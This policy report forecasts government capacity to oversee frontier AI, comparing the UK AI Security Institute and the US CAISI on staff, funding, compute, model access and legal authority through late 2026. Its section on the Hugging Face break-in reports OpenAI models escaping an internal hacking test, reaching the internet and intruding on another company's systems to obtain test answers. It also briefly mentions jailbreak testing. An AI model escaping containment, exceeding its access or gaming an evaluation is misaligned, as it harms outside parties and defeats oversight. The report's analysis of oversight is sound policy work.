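# Forecasting Government Capacity to Oversee Frontier AI

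## What counts as government capacity to oversee frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Oversight capacity is a government's ability to test these models, understand them, set rules for them and act on them. Governments began to build specialised bodies for this only in late 2023, so forecasters have only a short record to extrapolate from, even for the oldest. A forecast of the next few years has to address both how much capacity states will have and what they will use it for.

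The term "frontier AI" took its policy meaning largely from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control. A model counts as frontier before anyone has shown it to be dangerous, because much of the proposed regulation would apply before that point. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute. It includes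 agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human intervention.

Under either definition, the frontier moves. A testing team whose staff stays the same still falls behind as new models become harder to test.

### What overseers do

Anderljung and colleagues call for a regulatory regime with three parts: standards for developers, visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. In practice, institutions divide the work into more tasks. They test models, before release if possible (pre-deployment testing), write and enforce rules, respond to incidents, and advise ministers. Outsiders rarely see this advice, but it may matter as much as the other tasks.

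Few governments have a single body that does all of this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models and has influence with ministers, but it has no regulatory powers of its own. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The European Commission, by contrast, has been able since 2 August 2026 to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

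Two papers differ on whether governments should do the technical part of oversight themselves. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) accepts that much of the most advanced testing will always happen inside the companies, but argues that a regulator with no testing practice of its own cannot audit them. It adds that more regulatory capacity brings a risk of abuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is much more doubtful about governments doing this work, pointing to fixed pay scales, slow hiring and agencies' late adoption of new technology. The papers disagree more about whether a civil service can supply what good oversight needs than about what those needs are, and a forecaster can check whether it can against hiring and testing records.

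### Five parts, and the weakest of them

Concern about whether governments have the capacity to oversee AI predates the current models. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described American government expertise as scattered across many agencies and too low even in total. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) divided institutional capacity into technical capacity, including access to computing power, and human capacity. Experience since then suggests a longer list. In this report, capacity has five parts: staff, money, compute, access to models and legal authority.

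Staff means people who can design a test and interpret its result, along with the lawyers and investigators who can act on it. An institution that hires outside contractors still needs its own staff because, as *Foundations for the Future* points out, someone inside has to know what to ask them. Money means funds an institution can spend now, not a sum in a draft bill. Compute is the computing power used to run and test models, and a shortage of it can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute tested a new Anthropic model on simulated cyber attacks in spring 2026, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving at the largest computing budget the testers allowed.

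Access means being able to examine a model, preferably before release, and to see how its developer trained and tested it. Legal authority is the power to demand that access, or to require changes or a delay when the results are bad.

A hypothetical example shows how the parts of capacity interact. A country's new institute has enough staff to examine twelve models a year, enough money for ten and enough compute for eight, but developers are free to refuse access and hand over only three. The institute therefore examines three, and would still examine three if parliament doubled its budget. If parliament instead required developers to hand over every model, the institute could examine eight, the most its compute allows. If one of those eight turned out to give real help to someone making a pathogen, and the new law covered only access, the institute could ask the developer to act but could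 not compel it.

The arithmetic is a little too strict, because governments can convert some of the parts into others, though slowly and with drawbacks. They can use money to hire staff and buy compute, and authority to compel access. Trust can partly substitute for authority. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits UK AISI with a level of pre-release access that no other independent body has achieved, and the institute got it by winning the developers' confidence. Developers can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily. Still, the example shows why a budget, the figure newspapers report most readily, can be a poor measure of overall capacity.

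The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), is the clearest real case of expertise without authority. Transformer reported that it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and appeared to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced the model offline. The tests seem to have had little bearing on that decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers. No one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, so a larger budget alone would not solve the problem. Brussels has roughly the opposite problem, with wide powers but, by one campaigner's count in Soares, about 35 people working on enforcement.

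### Attention, announcements and empty posts

Some things look like capacity from a distance. The United States in November 2026 offers examples of most of them.

Public attention to AI was near its peak while CAISI, the US testing body, was, if anything, shrinking. After a run of failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, put anxiety about AI at "12 out of 10", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The causes of the failures are in dispute. Federal officials spoke of separate technical failures, while *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, blamed patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found. In the same month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, described CAISI as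 a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

Announcements and bills that have not passed are weak evidence of capacity. In October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) lists its four leaders, all of whom had other jobs: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. Such a group may well make decisions faster, but it does not by itself add anyone who can test a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from 10 November that would make government review compulsory before release. For now, federal access is voluntary under an executive order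 of 2 June, which expressly rules out licensing.

Some posts are empty or filled only temporarily. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for its AI Office, the department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Vedomosti, when the White House replaced its national cyber director in November, the intelligence director, who was already busy with the Super Intelligence Force, took over the office until the Senate votes on a successor.

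The World Internet Conference tried to measure the gap between rules and practice across 24 countries, and did not count adopting a rule as implementing it. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting standards in 16 countries, for incident reporting in 6, and for controlling how models are deployed in 5. The figure for resources and implementation, 7 of 24, needs careful reading because a country must have binding rules for its own departments' use of AI to score well. A country with excellent model testers but no such rules would fail. The method also records whether an arrangement exists, not how large it is, and counts it as absent if there is no public evidence of it. The pattern is still believable, because a committee can write standards, but controlling deployment requires most of the five parts at once.

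Attention sometimes turns into capacity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation tends to come in short bursts between long lulls, often after a scare. Attention may therefore be a leading indicator, a sign that tends to change before capacity does, but it is uncertain how often attention turns into capacity.

### Capacity for what

A government can use the same testers for different aims. One is to reduce catastrophic risk, which means very large harm such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over AI systems. Another is ordinary security against fraud, ransomware and espionage, which police and intelligence services already fight in older forms. A third is competitiveness, which means strengthening the country's own AI industry and its position against rivals.

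One cyber test can serve all three purposes: managing catastrophic risk, ordinary security and competitiveness. From its result, a minister might learn that a model could help to disable a power grid, and hospitals might learn which defences to fix this month. If the model comes from a rival country, the result might persuade buyers to choose a domestic one. Catastrophic risk and ordinary security overlap because a thief or a saboteur may exploit the same flaw. They differ in the scale of the harm and whether anyone can undo it. Competitiveness is more distinct from the other two. CAISI tests foreign models as well as American ones, and it sits in a department whose stated mission is economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving it elsewhere for that reason.

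So forecasters can't use headcount to answer the second question, because an institute can change direction without hiring or dismissing anyone. Better evidence is what the institute tests for and whether a bad result can delay a product.

### From Bletchley to November 2026

In November 2023 Britain founded its AI Safety Institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The nations at the summit commissioned a recurring scientific assessment, whose second full edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States and Japan also set up safety institutes. *Signals in the Noise* describes this first wave of institutes as technical, governmental and focused on safety.

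Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months, both towards national security. The United States replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in its centre's name the same year. A proposed British law to make evaluation mandatory had not passed by early 2026.

Two shocks then changed AI oversight in 2026. The first came in April, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, and the American executive order on voluntary access followed on 2 June. The second came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, a date set long before. In September Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.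 The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. By late November California was suing OpenAI over its safeguards, and Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress in January.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It is a general-purpose model that is skilled enough with software to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says that the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described the aim as giving the software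 industry time to prepare.

The count of flaws is the developer's own claim, but UK AISI has tested Mythos Preview independently. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems.

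These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AI Security Institute testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but said they could not tell how it would fare against well-defended ones. Their caution was reasonable, but a newer version soon completed every simulation the institute had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

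Governments were in an awkward position because a company, rather than a government, had judged the company's model too dangerous for general release and chosen which defenders would get it first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models.

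Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the intruders were its own models. It had been measuring their hacking ability in an internal test, with their usual refusals reduced. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. OpenAI found no evidence of a wider purpose and described the models as fixated on a narrow goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's later technical report, the company had missed several warnings in the preceding weeks.

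The incident revealed a gap in oversight. Most governments had planned to test models before deployment, on the assumption that danger begins at release. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an examiner waiting for a product launch would not have seen it. To catch such a case, an authority would need access during development, or at least a legal right to receive incident reports promptly.

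The investigation was also run privately. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to study the agents' behaviour, and they published 91 pages on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had limited their task to the events of 7 to 13 July, leaving OpenAI to give its own account of the earlier warnings.

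## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has the largest known budget of any government body that tests frontier AI models. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million.

For most of its existence the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT on his first day in office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

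### Budget and staff

Official figures for the institute cover different periods and different groups of staff. In February 2024 a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate had roughly 200 officials between them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The multi-year Spending Review of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). In its annual report to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff. The AI Security Institute gave a similar staff figure on its website in June 2026 and put its funding at £66 million per financial year. The most recent funding is an extra £120 million in the Budget of 28 October 2026, a sum HM Treasury announced four days early (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

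| Date | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the Frontier AI Taskforce | – |
| February 2024 | – | Roughly 200 officials, including the AI Policy Directorate (Parallel Parliament) |
| June 2025 | £240 million in the Spending Review (Civil Service World) | – |
| March 2026 | – | More than 100 technical staff (DSIT) |
| June 2026 | £66 million per financial year (AI Security Institute) | 100+ technical staff (AI Security Institute) |
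| October 2026 | £120 million extra, period not stated (HM Treasury) | – |

A column in Mint gives £240 million as a sum the institute received in 2025 and £66 million as its annual budget. These figures probably describe much the same money. The government's current research settlement runs for four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and £240 million over four years is £60 million a year.

The 2024 and 2026 staff figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 number includes policy officials who never worked for the institute, while the 2026 numbers leave out its own policy, operations and strategy teams. "More than 100" is also a minimum, so it would still be true if the institute hired 40 more researchers or lost a few.

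HM Treasury did not say how many years the extra £120 million covers. Neither techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), an industry association's summary of the Budget, nor The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the period. Over three years, the money would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by 60%, to about £106 million. Over four years, it would add £30 million a year. Spending it all in one year would almost triple the budget, an increase that an institute with little more than 100 technical staff could hardly absorb. Three years is a reasonable guess because it would carry the money to the end of the research settlement, and because HM Treasury gave three years for the AI Economics Institute, another item in the same package. A forecast that treats £120 million as an annual increase is almost certainly wrong.

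Comparisons with CAISI, the American testing centre, vary because they use different American figures. Mint compares the British budget of £66 million (about $88 million at the October exchange rate) with the $10 million that Congress appropriates for CAISI each year, which makes UK AISI nearly nine times as large. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it counts $15 million for CAISI this year, which is the appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both calculations are correct, but the lower ratio better reflects what the two bodies can spend now, and the higher one what each can count on after the loan runs out. If the extra British money covers three years, UK AISI will have about $141 million a year, more than nine times CAISI's current funds including the loan.

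UK AISI's lead over CAISI is smaller in staff than in funding, so it also has more money per person. Transformer put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. UK AISI's funding includes more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

### Why it grew

The most obvious explanation is that powerful ministers wanted it. The institute began under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and received new money under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Few government bodies so young keep their funding through that many changes of leadership. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in February 2025, he said Britain had built the largest government team in the world for understanding AI's capabilities and risks, according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

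Closeness to ministers also has drawbacks. Raconteur reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned after Burnham's reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko said in the House of Lords that the new department that took over most of DSIT's work would take 12 months to settle, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He was not speaking of the Cabinet Office, but he also asked for reassurance about the institute.

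The link to the prime minister also depended heavily on one person, Jade Leung. At the end of September 2026, she gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course, but that person may have no connection with the institute.

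A second explanation is the institute's design. The institute describes itself as a startup inside government, and it does its own research instead of only commissioning or reviewing other people's. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Some of its first outside users came through Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI models. Researchers who want to publish and build things may accept a government job like this even if they would refuse an ordinary policy post.

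Design can't be the whole explanation. CAISI has strong researchers too, including a former head of alignment at OpenAI, yet it has stayed small. The startup style may also have made the UK institute less attentive to Parliament. In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. One slow reply is weak evidence about its culture, but the institute has reason to answer MPs promptly because it asks Parliament for money and may one day ask it for powers.

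Exemptions from normal civil service practice are the hardest of these explanations to assess. The institute has a special pay scheme for technical staff, which removes one of the usual obstacles to hiring them. There is much less public evidence that it was exempt from the ordinary rules on recruitment, procurement or management. It was a directorate of a ministry rather than a legally separate agency, so most civil service rules probably applied. DSIT also credited a wider effort to bring outside AI experts into the department, which suggests that other parts of the department also had some freedom to hire in unusual ways.

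There is better evidence that others used the institute's results. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the main developers. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI. The developers had little reason to include these findings unless they had some value. Within government, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority on cyber security. The security minister cited the institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in his April 2026 speech to the CyberUK conference.

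It is harder to show that the tests made models safer. The institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute had been helping companies strengthen these protections, but the companies had commercial reasons to do so anyway, and the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

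The government committed £100 million in 2023, before the institute had any results, so political sponsorship must explain most of its start. By the 2025 Spending Review the institute had a track record, and ministers who had not created it chose to keep funding it. Its research design and pay scheme probably mattered because they let it use the early money to hire staff who produced results. A country that copied the design without the political sponsorship could end up with a body like CAISI.

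### Access without legal authority

UK AISI has no statute of its own. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot stop or delay a release. It relies on voluntary agreements, which worked well enough until the autumn of 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to receive both of the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

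Then Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

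Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had examined them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* cited Politico's story and reported that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that an American official described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

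On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described this as a resumption of testing. The announcement left some doubt about which models were covered, because Narayan did not name them all and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported White House request. He acknowledged the weakness of relying on other countries' technology, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it did so.

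The episode changes what forecasters should infer from UK AISI's record, because developers' trust did not protect the institute's access when the American government had its own reasons to object. Britain regained at least some access through diplomacy, but that took several weeks, during which companies were releasing new models.

### The missing bill

Ministers have resisted giving the institute powers of its own. When asked in July 2025 whether it planned to do so, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals, for example, and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This is sensible for many ordinary products, but it does not settle who would deal with a model that can attack computer networks before any hospital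 or bank has bought it.

Labour had promised comprehensive AI legislation. No bill appeared under Starmer, and there was still no movement under Burnham by the autumn of 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government also rejected a "kill switch", a means of shutting down an AI model in an emergency.

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced his own bill in September. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI able to neutralise or displace human authorities and so seriously damage British security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the inputs needed to build such systems, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. The bill had no government support, without which bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

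The government's plan is narrower. Narayan said in October that it would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plan contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. She said even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services who suffer them. If so, a power company attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not.

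In November the Commons committee that covers business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to access models or halt unsafe development, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants the rules to apply during training and testing as well as at release, which would cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face.

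The committee would give these powers to a new regulator and leave UK AISI to supply technical evidence. A good argument for the split is that developers may show less to testers who can also punish them, and the institute currently relies on their willingness to show it a great deal. But the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the institute's findings, so Britain would have to recruit a second group of specialists or have the two bodies share one.

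A law would not fully solve the access problem either. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the condition would not have applied. If the American government forbade a company to share a model with the institute, and the company planned to offer that model in Britain, it would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. Legal powers would help most when a developer was reluctant and the American government had no strong view.

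### Other security money in the October Budget

UK AISI's £120 million was part of a larger group of security programmes. Before the Budget, HM Treasury listed three others with sums attached:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, with model credits from AI companies on top. The remaining £65 million is for surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.
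- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for security flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence and includes a £25 million fund for British companies.

Together with the institute's £120 million, these programmes come to £415 million, which matches techUK's total for AI security. Only the institute's share, 29% of the total, clearly pays for examining frontier models. The other programmes mostly use AI to defend the country against attackers and diseases. They could reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but a minister could not learn from them whether a model was dangerous.

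The status of another body, the National Agentic Security Unit, is less certain. Professional Security (2026), a trade publication, reported that the Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit does not appear among the security programmes in HM Treasury's advance release, or in techUK's summary after the Budget. Ministers may have added it late, and techUK may have left it out. The idea fits the government's other plans, since Narayan said on 12 October that UK AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital department would work out how to contain such incidents.

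If the unit opens, it will come closer to overseeing frontier AI than the biosecurity or cyber defence programmes do. But its investigators would first have to learn of an incident, and no British law currently requires AI developers to report one to them.

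## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is the US government's main body for testing frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI has had three names since 2023, but its annual appropriation has stayed at $10 million. By November 2026, some of its officials were also reporting informally to the White House.

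### From safety institute to CAISI

President Joe Biden's administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under his executive order on AI. Its first tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible AI development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. An executive order is a weak basis for an institution because the next president can revoke it without Congress, as Donald Trump did within a week of returning to office in January 2025. The institute stayed open, probably because Congress, not the order, provided its funding.

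The center's work began to change before it was renamed. In early 2025, Wired reported that staff had been told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" when evaluating AI systems, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

Jobs at NIST were also under threat that year. The administration asked Congress to cut $325 million from NIST's fiscal 2026 budget, more than a quarter of the total, and NIST could hardly have made that cut without losing staff. A House panel rejected it and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The final deal in January 2026 also left out most of the cuts Trump sought at science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. NIST received $1.85 billion. But much of the increase went to outside projects chosen by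 members of Congress, and money for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre's stated aims moved towards competitiveness, but it kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for national security risks, so its work changed less than the announcement suggested.

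### Changes at the top and a halt to publication

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House forced him out after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, AP reported in November.

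The testing itself seemed to be going well. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that developers often gave the centre versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. With the usual safeguards in place, testers may learn how well a model refuses requests but not what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. The agreements also cover tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

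By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This number is hard to compare with the 30 or more models that UK AISI says it has tested, since one model can go through several evaluations. Still, it shows that a body with $10 million a year could do a fair amount of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, so the three new agreements gave it working relationships with most of the leading American developers.

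The White House then had the centre take down its announcement of the new agreements while officials finished an executive order on voluntary federal access to models. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and days later the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The centre kept testing models and sharing the results within government.

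The pause in publishing the centre's model assessments, which members of Congress began asking about in August, was still in force in November. There is a reasonable case for withholding some results, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers do the same. But the pause applied to the assessments generally, so outside researchers lost the chance to check the centre's methods or build on its findings. Forecasters also lost one of the few public measures of what the centre produces.

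In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its latest name. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump had directed the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### How many people work there

No yearly headcount for CAISI appears to be public, so a forecaster cannot plot its growth. The best clue is Transformer's July 2026 estimate that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the comparison was with UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI had about 30 people, though it could have had more if the British figure included policy and operations teams.

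A staff of thirty is at least consistent with the budget. An appropriation of $10 million would come to about $330,000 a person, which would have to cover salaries, computing and everything else.

Burns and Fall are the two known departures at the top. AP also mentions other departures without giving a number. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. In such a small group, a few resignations could remove most of the expertise in one field, such as biology or network security, while barely changing the total headcount.

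### Ten million dollars, three years running

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, which is a law that permits spending up to a given sum on a purpose. It then passes an appropriation, which is a separate law that provides the money, normally for one fiscal year. The fiscal year runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends. CAISI has no authorising law of its own, but Congress has appropriated money for it.

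CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 sum was a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the law, which gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement and let it spend "up to" $10 million through CAISI. NIST's budget slides put the centre's starting point at $11 million, without explaining the difference.

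A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to upgrade their technology, raises the centre's funds this year to about $15 million. When the loan runs out, its funding will fall back to $10 million unless Congress adds more. A House proposal in June would have authorised money to repay some of the loan, which suggests the centre may have to do so.

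Four other figures appear in reports about CAISI's budget, and none of them is money the centre can spend yet.

| Annual sum | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Enacted, as a maximum |
| $5 million | Half of the Technology Modernization Fund loan | Available for two years |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved by a House committee |
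| $28 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress |
| $100 million | Amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |
| $100 million | Authorisation in the draft Great American AI Act | Not introduced by July 2026 |

### What H.R. 9363 would do

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would write the centre into law, so a president could no longer abolish it by cancelling an order, and would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The law would expire after five years.

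The bill would make the centre permanent and give it some money but almost no power. As drafted for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority and keeps developers' participation voluntary. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, so the bill would not by itself end the halt on public reports. No level of government could use information that a developer shares with the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. This might make companies more candid, but it would also stop regulators from acting on what they reveal.

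One provision would help with the centre's lack of influence by giving its director a place in any multi-agency White House process on AI policy and allowing the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Before the vote, members gave the centre more work without adding money to pay for it. The new work covers standards for AI agents, research into how to explain what models are doing, and assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research themselves.

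### The withdrawn amendment

Obernolte thought his own bill's $20 million was "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. Accounts of what happened next differ. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that a procedural rule stopped lawmakers' attempts to raise the sum before anyone formally introduced them. The rule keeps new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million.

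The House Science Committee's record supports a different sequence. It lists amendment 074, which would have raised the centre's authorisation to $100 million, as offered by Obernolte and withdrawn. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also describes him offering and then withdrawing it. He told colleagues that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, and that they would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor.

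So Transformer was probably wrong about the procedure but may still have been right about the reason. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he favoured a higher figure but wanted to authorise the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". A funding ceiling would explain that caution well. Obernolte's uncertainty about the right number is a weaker explanation, since he could have proposed $50 million. A month later, he also told a hearing again that the true need was close to $100 million a year.

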